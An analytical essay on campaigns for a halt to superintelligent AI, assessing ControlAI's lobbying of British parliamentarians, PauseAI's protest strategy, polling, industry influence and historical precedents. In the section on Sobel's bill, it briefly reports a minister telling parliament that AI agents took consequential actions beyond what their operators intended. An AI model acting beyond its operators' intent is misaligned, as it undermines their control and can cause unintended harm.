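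*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, offers a theory of how lobbying can work without changing anybody's mind. It tries to explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to persuade. Their answer is that a legislator supports far more causes than she has time to work on, and a lobbyist who gives her research, political intelligence and draft text makes it easier for her to work on one of those causes rather than another. The theory predicts that lobbying will increase allies' effort and have no effect on opponents.

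This account fits ControlAI's record rather well. An MP with three to five staff could not easily write a bill defining superintelligence, and ControlAI wrote one for Alex Sobel. If the account is right, Sobel by then had the information and the motive but lacked the time. It also suggests a limit to what lobbying can achieve, because such help is useful only to lawmakers who want the same thing as the lobbyist. A campaign can get a great deal of activity out of 70 allies this way and still be hundreds of votes short.

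### Broad support and weak pressure

Polls generally find majorities for strict limits on the most advanced AI. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in early 2025, 60% of Britons favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

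The wording makes these numbers look a little stronger than they are. The American figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first, and some of the second group may expect that proof quite soon. Neither question mentions any drawbacks. Support would probably fall, though perhaps not below half, if the questions mentioned that a ban might delay new medicines or that China might not join. Both organisations also campaign for restrictions, so they had an interest in asking questions that people would find easy to agree with.

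A politician also needs to know how many voters care enough to act on their opinion, which political scientists call salience. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and lets them answer in their own words. In 2025 the leading answers were about government, the economy and immigration, and hardly anyone mentioned AI. Immigration, the economy and the health service led a similar Ipsos poll in Britain. The AI incidents of summer 2026 may well have changed this somewhat, but ControlAI's own plan lists getting superintelligence into the top ten issues as a step still to be achieved.

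A majority in a poll can carry little weight with an MP if few of those people would change their vote over the issue. Suppose 40,000 people vote in a constituency and 60% of them, or 24,000, support a ban on superintelligence. If one in 200 of those supporters would change their vote over it, the MP stands to gain or lose 120 votes. Now suppose that 10% of voters, or 4,000 people, oppose the ban, and that one in 20 of them, or 200 people, would change their vote because they work for a technology company or hope for a new data centre. An MP worried about her seat would then side with the opponents, even though the poll shows a majority for the ban.

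PauseAI wants to raise the one-in-200 figure. Da Rui and Fournes think part of the problem is that worried people keep quiet because they assume their view is unpopular, so each person who speaks up should make it easier for the next. People may also keep quiet because they are not very worried. Polls that only measure support for a ban cannot distinguish between these two groups.

Frightening people may not help either. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline sent 101,451 people a message about climate change, and some of them got an extra paragraph about the threat to their health or their food. 50CAN reports that the extra paragraphs made people more favourable to environmental policy but reduced petition signatures, by 13% with the health message and 15% with the food message. Nobody seems to have repeated this with AI. If warnings about extinction work the same way, a campaign's most alarming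 message could improve its poll numbers while reducing the number of letters that politicians see.

Even large organisations struggle to turn concern into contact with politicians. According to lgonza, in 2023 Greenpeace UK knocked on 50,000 doors and collected 223,737 pledges to vote with the climate in mind, but its supporters sent only 10,315 emails to candidates, about one for every 22 pledges.

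Friends of the Earth did much better with its Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005 and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs in support of a binding climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months later, and parliament passed it in 2008. This is perhaps the best British precedent for PauseAI's theory, since the law was the first of its kind in the world and would affect powerful industries. But Friends of the Earth had advantages that PauseAI lacks: well over a hundred staff, a coalition of more than a hundred organisations, and a public that mostly already accepted that climate change was real.

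### The industry's access and money

Lawmakers who consider a halt will also hear from the companies it would stop. In the British government's published records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, held 314 of the 530 meetings and none with ControlAI. Industry voices outnumbered all others at the department by nearly nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total.

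The comparison of 530 with one exaggerates the imbalance, as lgonza and the co-author acknowledge. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, and had met them more than 160 times by May 2026. Ministers are also supposed to meet companies, and a company that meets them about building a data centre is not necessarily arguing against regulation. Even so, the imbalance at the lead department is probably real, and the count leaves out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers. The imbalance also matters for ControlAI's assumption that ministers will pick up the mood of parliament, because they hear the industry's views directly about five times a week.

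Donors get meetings with lawmakers more easily, though perhaps not in every setting. According to 50CAN, when Michelle Chin and colleagues asked 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff to fill in a mock diary, the staff gave priority to constituents and no significant weight to links with political donors. One would expect staff to choose this way while researchers were watching. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman later sent real meeting requests to 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the request described the visitors as donors.

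In the United States, the industry can also spend money on elections. A super PAC called Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to back candidates friendly to AI development. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025, more than 200 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

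A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, so the rate is a poor measure of its influence. Its spending might instead work by deterring other lawmakers. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, mostly on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Both candidates lost, though they might have lost anyway. Every other member of Congress could see that opposing the industry might draw similar spending against them, and the next year Congress passed a law that the industry wanted, with a good number of Democratic votes. A politician who privately supports a halt to AI development has to weigh that kind of threat against the gratitude of voters who may not remember the issue.

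Research on lobbying suggests that the AI industry's advantage comes less from money than from defending existing policy. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington across the Clinton and Bush administrations for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). On about 60% of them, policy had not changed at all after four years. Neither lobbying budgets nor campaign donations predicted who won, although *Writing your representatives* notes that the researchers were wary of this result. Rich and poor groups are often on the same side, and spending by opponents can cancel out. Defenders of an existing policy usually win because a bill has to survive many stages and its opponents need to stop it only once.

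Corporate lobbying can still make a difference in a close fight. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that it lowered the 2009 Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Inaction favours AI companies, because they can keep training larger models as long as no law forbids it. When they want a new law, they face the same obstacles as everyone else. Much of the industry supported a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

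### How the two predictions hold up

The simplest form of PauseAI's prediction is wrong. Nearly half of the British politicians who did not already support ControlAI's campaign signed its statement after a meeting, by lgonza's count, and more than 70 parliamentarians later asked the prime minister to back a ban. Most of them had probably heard little about superintelligence from their voters. Many backbenchers seemed to lack information, and some were willing to act once they had it.

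They risked fairly little, though. A backbencher who writes to the prime minister might annoy the whips, but she has not voted against her party or given up an investment in her constituency. Later signatures may also be weaker evidence of conviction than early ones. In an experiment on the petition website Change.org, also described by 50CAN, petitions that displayed more signatures attracted somewhat more new ones. This effect helps ControlAI gain supporters, but the hundredth may sign because 99 others have, rather than because the argument is persuasive.

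The briefings have not yet shown that informed lawmakers will make a real sacrifice, and the British government's refusal suggests that some will not. PauseAI's account explains that refusal better than a lack of information does, because ministers are responsible for growth and investment and hear constantly from the companies that promise both. The ministers might also have understood the case and disagreed with it, which neither group's theory really allows for.

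The experiments on voters' messages suggest that a few constituents can change a vote on a bill that has little organised opposition. That supports PauseAI's mechanism, but not necessarily its plan. If 22 calls do as much as 65, a movement would do better to spread its supporters across many districts than to concentrate them in a few. PauseAI can answer that a fight with the AI industry would need far more than 22 calls. That seems likely, but none of the experiments covered such a fight.

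## What research on other causes says about protest

Protests grow when opinion is already moving. If a government then changes course, the marches may have caused the change, or the shift in opinion may have caused both. Comparing towns that had large protests with those that had small ones doesn't solve this problem, because a town that turns out a big crowd was probably different beforehand. Researchers can randomly choose which legislators get phone calls, but they can't easily do the same with protests. The best studies therefore rely on chance events, unrelated to politics, that made some protests larger than others.

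### Rain on the Tea Party

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing US income tax, a new conservative movement called the Tea Party held more than 500 rallies against the federal government's policies. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. It rained on some of the rallies, and Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the rain to estimate what the rallies achieved:

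1. They classed a county as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch fell that day. This was true of 588 of their 2,758 counties.
2. They compared counties where rain was about equally likely at that time of year, judging by weather records since 1980, so that they were not comparing wet regions with deserts. They also adjusted for population, income, race and past votes.
3. They checked that the rainy and dry counties had voted alike in 2008, before the rallies, and found no significant difference.
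4. They measured how much the rain reduced attendance.
5. They measured how differently the rainy and dry counties voted in the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives.
6. They divided the difference in votes by the difference in attendance.

Rain kept away 0.082% of a county's population, which was about half of the average turnout. In dry counties, the number of people voting Republican in 2010 was higher by 1.04% of the population. Dividing one by the other gives

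1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 12.7

extra Republican votes for each extra protester. The paper's own figure is 12.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 21. The Democratic vote hardly changed, so the rallies probably worked mostly by getting more Republican voters to the polls.

Members of Congress from dry districts also voted more conservatively afterwards, casting about one more conservative vote among the 24 that the American Conservative Union scored in 2010. Democratic members from those districts were nine percentage points more likely to retire.

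These effects had not faded by 2010. If politicians had only learned from the rallies what voters already thought, the gap between rainy and dry districts should have closed as other information came in. Instead, dry counties had about 13% more local organisers a year later, and their 2010 rallies were much bigger. Madestam and colleagues conclude that, by bringing people together, the rallies built a movement that then changed other people's views. This is the best evidence for PauseAI's idea that organising builds on itself.

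The figure of 12.6 votes depends on the assumption that rain affected later politics only by keeping people at home. But rain may also have made the rallies less inspiring for those who came, and local newspapers in rainy areas ran 20–25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week. Some of the effect credited to each protester may therefore be due to press coverage. The difference between rainy and dry counties is better supported, because when the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, no date produced a combined effect as large.

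The Tea Party also had an easier task than campaigners for an AI halt. It was pushing a major party further in a direction it already leaned, and its supporters could vote for that party in an election the next year. It was also far larger. Its rallies took place in 542 counties and drew an average of 815 protesters per county, whereas the London march against AI in February 2026 drew about 300 people.

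### Which protests persuade

The civil rights movement is the usual example of protest that changed a country's priorities. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after police in Birmingham, Alabama, had turned dogs and fire hoses on young marchers, 48% did. The figure then fell almost as quickly. Protest can evidently help raise public attention to an issue very quickly, but a movement may have only a few months to use that attention.

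In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied how protests affected voting. According to PoliSciData, nonviolent protests were associated with a Democratic presidential vote 1.6–2.5% higher in nearby counties, especially when police or white mobs attacked the protesters. Violence by protesters probably moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, which may have decided the election. The evidence on violence is stronger, because Wasow used rainfall to estimate its effect but had only observational data on nonviolent protest.

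The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present, since racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. AI protest differs in another way. Peaceful civil rights marchers won sympathy partly because Americans saw how they were mistreated, whereas the police offered StopAI's members a place on the pavement when the group chained OpenAI's door.

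Experiments with politicians can isolate the features of a protest that persuade them. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave showed 269 Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration for a more humane asylum procedure. The researchers varied the protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, the four qualities that PauseAI takes from Charles Tilly. They then asked the politicians how important the issue was, whether they agreed with the protesters and what they intended to do.

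Numbers and unity had the most influence and affected all three answers. Worthiness affected only the politicians' position, and commitment only the importance they gave the issue. The politicians' existing opinions still strongly influenced their answers. The study supports PauseAI's efforts to keep everyone asking for the same thing, but is less encouraging for StopAI, whose plan relies on a few people showing extraordinary commitment. The study is limited because the politicians only reported what they intended to do and didn't have to do it. It also compared stronger protests with weaker ones, so it can't show that a small protest is better than none.

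In a later experiment, *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) described imaginary protests to 1,003 local politicians and got a different ranking. Peaceful protests got the most favourable reactions, while large ones mainly affected what a party put on its agenda. The rankings may differ partly because Leuschner varied how peaceful the protest was, which Wouters and Walgrave did not do.

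Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations changed how much attention an issue received in parliament, government and legislation, partly through the media. But attention is an early step towards a halt. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* finds moderate evidence that protest affects public opinion and voting, and only mixed evidence that it affects policy.

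### How much the published studies can support

Michael Dickens critically reviewed this literature in *Do Protests Work?*. He had donated to PauseAI US and said he would prefer to find that protests work. He ignored laboratory studies and simple correlations, which left five natural experiments. These studies use chance events, in most cases rain, to approximate random assignment.

A study of the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 did not hold up when checked. It found that rain during the protests predicted the presidential vote, but so did rain in the weeks before the protests began, and six of nine such comparison periods gave statistically significant results. The study that held up best was of the first Earth Day, in April 1970. Rain in a county on that day predicted more birth defects there about ten years later, presumably because smaller demonstrations led to weaker support for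 controls on pollution. Rain on other days did not predict more birth defects.

Publication bias is harder to check, since studies that found no effect may never have been published. Dickens had too few studies to use the standard tests for missing ones, so he added an invented study with no effect for each real one and recalculated the averages. In the real studies of the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March, an extra 1% of the population protesting raised the favoured candidates' share of the vote by about 12 points. Adding the invented studies lowered the estimate to 6.4 points, and chance alone would produce a result that large about one time in nine.

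This is a harsh test, since it assumes that half the research is missing. Dickens concluded that the evidence was neither robust to publication bias nor especially vulnerable to it, and he remained 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. Social Change Lab was less careful in a discussion of *Protest movements*. It conceded some publication bias but argued that five positive studies out of five could hardly be luck, because the chance of that was 0.05⁵. The calculation assumes that every study gets published. If only positive ones do, a reader will see five out of five even if protest rarely works.

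There is more doubt about whether the results apply to AI than about whether they are true. All five natural experiments are about large, nationwide American protests, and Dickens notes that demands with so much support can't have been far outside the political mainstream. The studies provide little evidence about protests in which a few hundred people ask for something that most politicians have never considered.

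### The 3.5% figure

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, who found that no campaign in a dataset covering 1900 to 2006 failed if at least that share of the population actively participated at its peak. That is about 2.4 million people in Britain and about 12 million in the United States.

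Chenoweth has since cautioned against treating the figure as a law. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) points out that it describes past campaigns and that nobody has tested it as a target. Those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or win independence, not to change a policy. At least two failed despite passing the threshold, one in Brunei in 1962 and one in Bahrain after 2011, where more than 6% of the population took part. Most of the successful campaigns never reached 3.5%, and Chenoweth thinks organisation, leadership and momentum probably matter as much as size.

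The figure also has the problem the rainfall studies were designed to avoid, since people may join in huge numbers because a regime already looks weak. Democratic governments can refuse to give way to very large protests on a single policy. PauseAI's British branch imagines a prime minister giving way at a turnout of around a million. Around that many people marched in London in February 2003 against the coming invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

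### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Case histories can't isolate the effect of protest as well as the rainfall studies do, but they cover events more like an AI halt. In the late 1990s Europe almost stopped adopting genetically modified (GM) crops, which a few powerful companies were selling and governments had hoped to profit from.

The first large shipments of GM crops reached Europe in 1996. That March, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Both events made people more suspicious of what was being done to their food, though neither involved GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

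Environmental groups, farmers, consumer organisations and religious groups campaigned together against GM food. Their protests were mostly small and theatrical. In one, people dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to stop selling GM food. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and the other big chains had followed by the spring of 1999. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Lawful protest doesn't explain the whole decline, because some activists also destroyed trial crops, which made research more expensive.

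Governments brought about the halt in EU approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops and foods. From 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the EU had approved, and in June 1999 five of them declared that they would block new approvals. The EU approved no new GM crop or food between late 1998 and 2004.

Elite lobbying had prepared the way. Green politicians and campaigners had pushed for regulation in the 1980s, when most Europeans had barely heard of the technology, and in 1990 the EU passed a law requiring approval before anyone released a GM organism. The law did not ban anything, but it meant ministers could refuse approval when public opinion turned. By then Green parties were also in government in France, Germany and elsewhere, so some ministers wanted to use that power.

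The formal stop ended in 2004, after the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization, but its effects lasted much longer. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed, and American companies kept developing new crops. Europeans who did not want GM food in their shops still got most of what they had asked for, but a European halt to AI that left American companies free to continue would give PauseAI very little of what it wants.

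### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign, whose demand most resembles a halt in AI development, did not achieve its goal. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. Around a million people rallied in New York's Central Park in June 1982. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and that autumn voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums on a freeze supported it.

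The nuclear freeze movement had allies in Congress, led by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was not binding, and about three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Some members were plainly willing to support a freeze in principle while funding the weapons it would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. President Reagan opposed it throughout, and in 1984 he won 49 states against an opponent who had endorsed it.

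Neither superpower froze its arsenal, but the movement may have helped bring about later agreements. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that protests in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards negotiation. He notes that Reagan first proposed removing these missiles in 1981, when European governments were under heavy pressure from demonstrators. Other historians give more credit to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. The protests and Gorbachev were probably both necessary, and no natural experiment, such as rain on protest days, can separate their effects.

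Private persuasion also played a part, especially on the Soviet side, where citizens could not freely organise. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes how Western and Soviet scientists who met at conferences brought arms control proposals to Soviet leaders. Some of these scientists helped persuade Gorbachev to extend the Soviet halt to nuclear testing, even though the United States had not joined it.

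The 1987 treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. In 1992, about eight years after the freeze movement had lost most of its force, Congress imposed a moratorium on American test explosions, and successive presidents kept to it for decades. Testing was one of the three activities Forsberg had wanted to stop, so the movement's record looked much better by 1992 than it had in 1984.

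### Local opposition to data centres

Since 2025, residents of American towns have stopped more AI infrastructure than any campaign against superintelligence has. They mostly object to noise, water use, higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, found that local opponents helped to block $18 billion of projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Heatmap, an energy news site, counted at least 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as the year before.

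Residents can stop a data centre quickly because the developer usually needs a local council to rezone land or supply water. They pack public meetings, and councillors may need only a few hundred votes to keep their seats. Professional lobbyists have mostly argued for data centres. In Chandler, Arizona, the former senator Kyrsten Sinema urged the city to accept one and warned that the federal government would soon take the choice away. The council rejected the project unanimously in December 2025.

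These victories are often incomplete. In August 2025, Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data centre city water. The developer switched to a design that needed less water and continued outside the city limits. A company that fails to win approval in one county can also seek it in another.

A statewide or national halt has been harder to win. In December 2025 Senator Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and legislators in at least six states had proposed temporary bans by February 2026. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The companies, building unions and towns that want the tax revenue can all lobby against a state ban. Residents who only wanted to protect their own town may lose interest once the project moves elsewhere.

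### What carries over to an AI halt

| | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear freeze | Data centres | AI halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree to a stop | A few national governments | Both superpowers | One local council | At least the United States and China |
| If officials did nothing | New crops stayed off the market | The arms race continued | The site usually could not go ahead | Training continues |
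| Harm that people feared | Unproven harm from food already on sale | A war they could easily imagine | Noise and higher bills within a year or two | Loss of control, mostly in the future |
| Time to a result | About three years | Seven years to a partial treaty | Often a few months | Unknown |

The second row seems to explain most of the difference in results. Opponents of GM crops and data centres succeeded where the other side needed permission that a nervous official could withhold. The freeze movement had to get two governments to do something new. The campaign for an AI halt is in the same position as the freeze movement for now, because a company can train a larger model without permission.

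This is a reason to take modest licensing laws more seriously than some campaigners do. The EU's 1990 law would have looked weak to anyone who wanted to stop GM crops, but it mattered a great deal once the public was alarmed. A law requiring approval for large training runs might matter in the same way, even if the regulator approved every run at first. It would have to include the power to refuse approval, because ministers could not block a training run under a law that only required companies to publish safety tests.

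The small size of the AI protests matters less than the Tea Party study suggests. A few dozen people in costume got GM crops into the newspapers, and journalists are already interested in AI. But small protests against GM crops succeeded in Europe because public opposition was rising, supermarkets feared losing customers and parties in government were sympathetic. AI companies are harder to boycott than supermarkets because many of their users pay nothing and their investors expect losses for years. An MP also has less reason to worry about 300 marchers than about 300 constituents who have each written to her.

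The harm from AI lies mostly in the future, which makes protest harder but doesn't necessarily doom it. Europeans rejected GM food even though nobody had shown that eating approved products made people ill. But they gave up almost nothing by refusing it, because GM soya was no tastier and hardly any cheaper for shoppers. People who use AI every day would have more to lose. PauseAI's proposal would let them keep today's systems, but they would still have to give up better ones. The data-centre fights suggest that people organise much more readily against a higher electricity bill than against extinction. People who join a movement because of their bills may be satisfied with cheaper electricity.

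The freeze is the only one of the three cases in which two rival states had to stop together. Its history gives some hope, since hostile governments eventually signed a treaty and verified compliance. But most of the public pressure was on one side, and the agreement came only after the other side had a leader who wanted it. Chinese citizens can't organise as Americans did in 1982, so protest would have to influence Beijing indirectly, by changing what Washington is willing to offer. The scientists' meetings that Evangelista describes may be a better model for reaching Chinese officials, but neither PauseAI nor ControlAI is much involved in such meetings.

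Time may be the hardest constraint. The GM campaign took about three years from the mad cow scare to the blocking of approvals, even with a suitable law already in place. The freeze took seven years to contribute to a treaty that covered only some of the weapons. Those timescales are tolerable if dangerous systems are a decade away, but if they are one or two years away, only the data-centre campaigns have worked fast enough, and they have mostly delayed or relocated construction.

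## What campaigning has produced in legislatures since 2023

Campaigners for an AI halt have made the most progress in the British parliament, where ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts. García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025. ControlAI's campaign statement had over 100 supporters by February 2026 and 125 by 5 May, according to lgonza. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put the number at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* Growth may have slowed, although ControlAI had by then begun asking its supporters to do more than sign.

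Of the 125 supporters, only the 93 at Westminster could vote on a ban. The other 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have no say over a UK-wide law on AI. The 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

The campaign's conversion rate is about 48.5%. lgonza and a co-author count only politicians who did not already support the campaign, and leave out those who signed without a meeting. If the rate held for all of the 160 or so meetings, they would have produced

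0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

signatures. At least 47 supporters therefore probably signed without a briefing, and constituents' emails account for only five to ten of them. Many of the rest may have followed colleagues, as García Martínez says they did, in which case the briefings did more than the conversion rate suggests. But it would be a mistake to expect half of the remaining MPs to sign if ControlAI briefed them. A politician who agrees to meet a stranger about superintelligence is probably more interested in it than one who ignores the email.

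ControlAI also counts two House of Lords debates in January 2026 among its results. In the debate on 8 January, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international prohibition, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. These requests match ControlAI's aims almost exactly, but the peer said he had cared about the subject since reading a book called *The Silicon Idol* and had first spoken about it in the Lords in his twenties. ControlAI may have helped to bring about the debate without being the source of his concern.

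Peers continued to question ministers about superintelligent AI. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records an oral question on 26 January, and Baroness Berger asked another on 3 February. Lord Leong answered for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament. Berger now leads ControlAI's campaign in parliament, but she told Ahmed that success would mean investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails", none of which would require a government to halt AI development.

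### The kill-switch amendment

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. Data centres would have to install and practise using the equipment needed to obey such an order, and could challenge the order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

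The amendment would not have halted AI development, since companies could have kept training larger models until something went badly wrong. ControlAI valued it partly for its wording, which the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says might put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The amendment would also have made the minister report on what could cause an AI emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

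NC12 was evidently not added to the bill. By September the bill was in the Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones, another of ControlAI's supporters, tabled his own kill switch proposal because ministers "currently lack clear statutory power" to order a shutdown. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is a fair objection to a kill switch as a defence against foreign AI systems, but it does not explain why a minister should lack the power to shut down a dangerous system in Britain.

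### Sobel's bill and why such bills rarely pass

ControlAI wrote its ban on superintelligence before it had an MP to introduce it. On its website, it invited parliamentarians who wanted to "table our bill" to get in touch, and published an endorsement from the actor Stephen Fry urging MPs to take it up. Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison sentences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. In his speech, Sobel told MPs that "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

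The government had already decided not to support Sobel. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day he spoke that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against threats to national security. A day earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) listed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. Narayan and Sobel were worried about many of the same events but disagreed about whether they justified a ban.

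Without the government's support, a bill like Sobel's has very little chance of becoming law. The government controls most of the Commons' time, and backbenchers' own bills normally get only 13 Fridays in a session. MPs who are drawn high in an annual ballot get priority on those Fridays. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law but puts the bill behind those from the ballot. If MPs have not reached it by the end of the day, a single member can block it by shouting "Object". If they do reach it, opponents can keep talking until time runs out, unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. Even if all of ControlAI's 46 or so supporters in the Commons attended instead of spending the Friday in their constituencies, they would be too few to do this alone.

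Backbench bills usually become law when the government helps. David Steel's bill to legalise abortion passed in 1967 because ministers, though officially neutral, gave it extra time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that backbench bills more often aim to raise awareness of an issue and put pressure on ministers.

Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, the debate on its general principle, for Friday 13 November. Six days later Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first on that subject in the main Commons chamber. MPs therefore probably never reached Sobel's bill on the 13th, since a proper debate on it would have been the first.

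Lake had expected to speak earlier, since *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) listed the debate for the evening of 26 October. He planned to ask ministers to restrict superintelligence, regulate the most powerful systems and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek international rules. Backbench debates like his do not oblige the government to act.

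About 70 people signed the letter to Andy Burnham in support of Sobel's bill, but it is perhaps more impressive than that number suggests. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service. They know what a government can deliver, so their support is harder to dismiss as naive. But they have less to lose than serving ministers, so the letter is weak evidence that anyone in office would publicly support the bill.

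### How fast is 125 signatures?

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's first 16 months in Britain with eight other British campaigns, which they picked for variety in method, size and political setting. They concluded that ControlAI's was among the fastest and most efficient they had found.

| Campaign | What supporters agreed to | Support | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on extinction risk and regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
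| Zero Hour | Backing for a Climate and Nature Bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against net zero policies | About 50 signatories | 3 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | A pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors | 2 months |
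| Greenpeace UK | A pledge to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | 12 months |
| Results UK | Membership of all-party groups | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |
| Friends of the Earth (Big Ask) | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

The closest match is Zero Hour, another small group asking politicians to back a particular policy. It gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI's 125 in 16 months works out at about 94. But the lead disappears if one counts only MPs, who decide whether a bill passes:

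- ControlAI: 46 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 35 MPs a year
- Zero Hour: 192 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 35 MPs a year
- People's Pledge: 87 MPs in its only year
- Big Ask: 412 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 118 MPs a year

ControlAI's advantage over Zero Hour therefore comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI still did well for a group with about three staff working with parliament on an issue most politicians had never heard of. The People's Pledge, by contrast, began with a sympathetic press and polls showing 61% support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days.

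Dividing by time also favours a young campaign. ControlAI's figure covers only its early period, when it could approach the most receptive politicians first, while Zero Hour's covers more than five years and a general election. But García Martínez found that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Telling which effect is stronger would take several more years of data.

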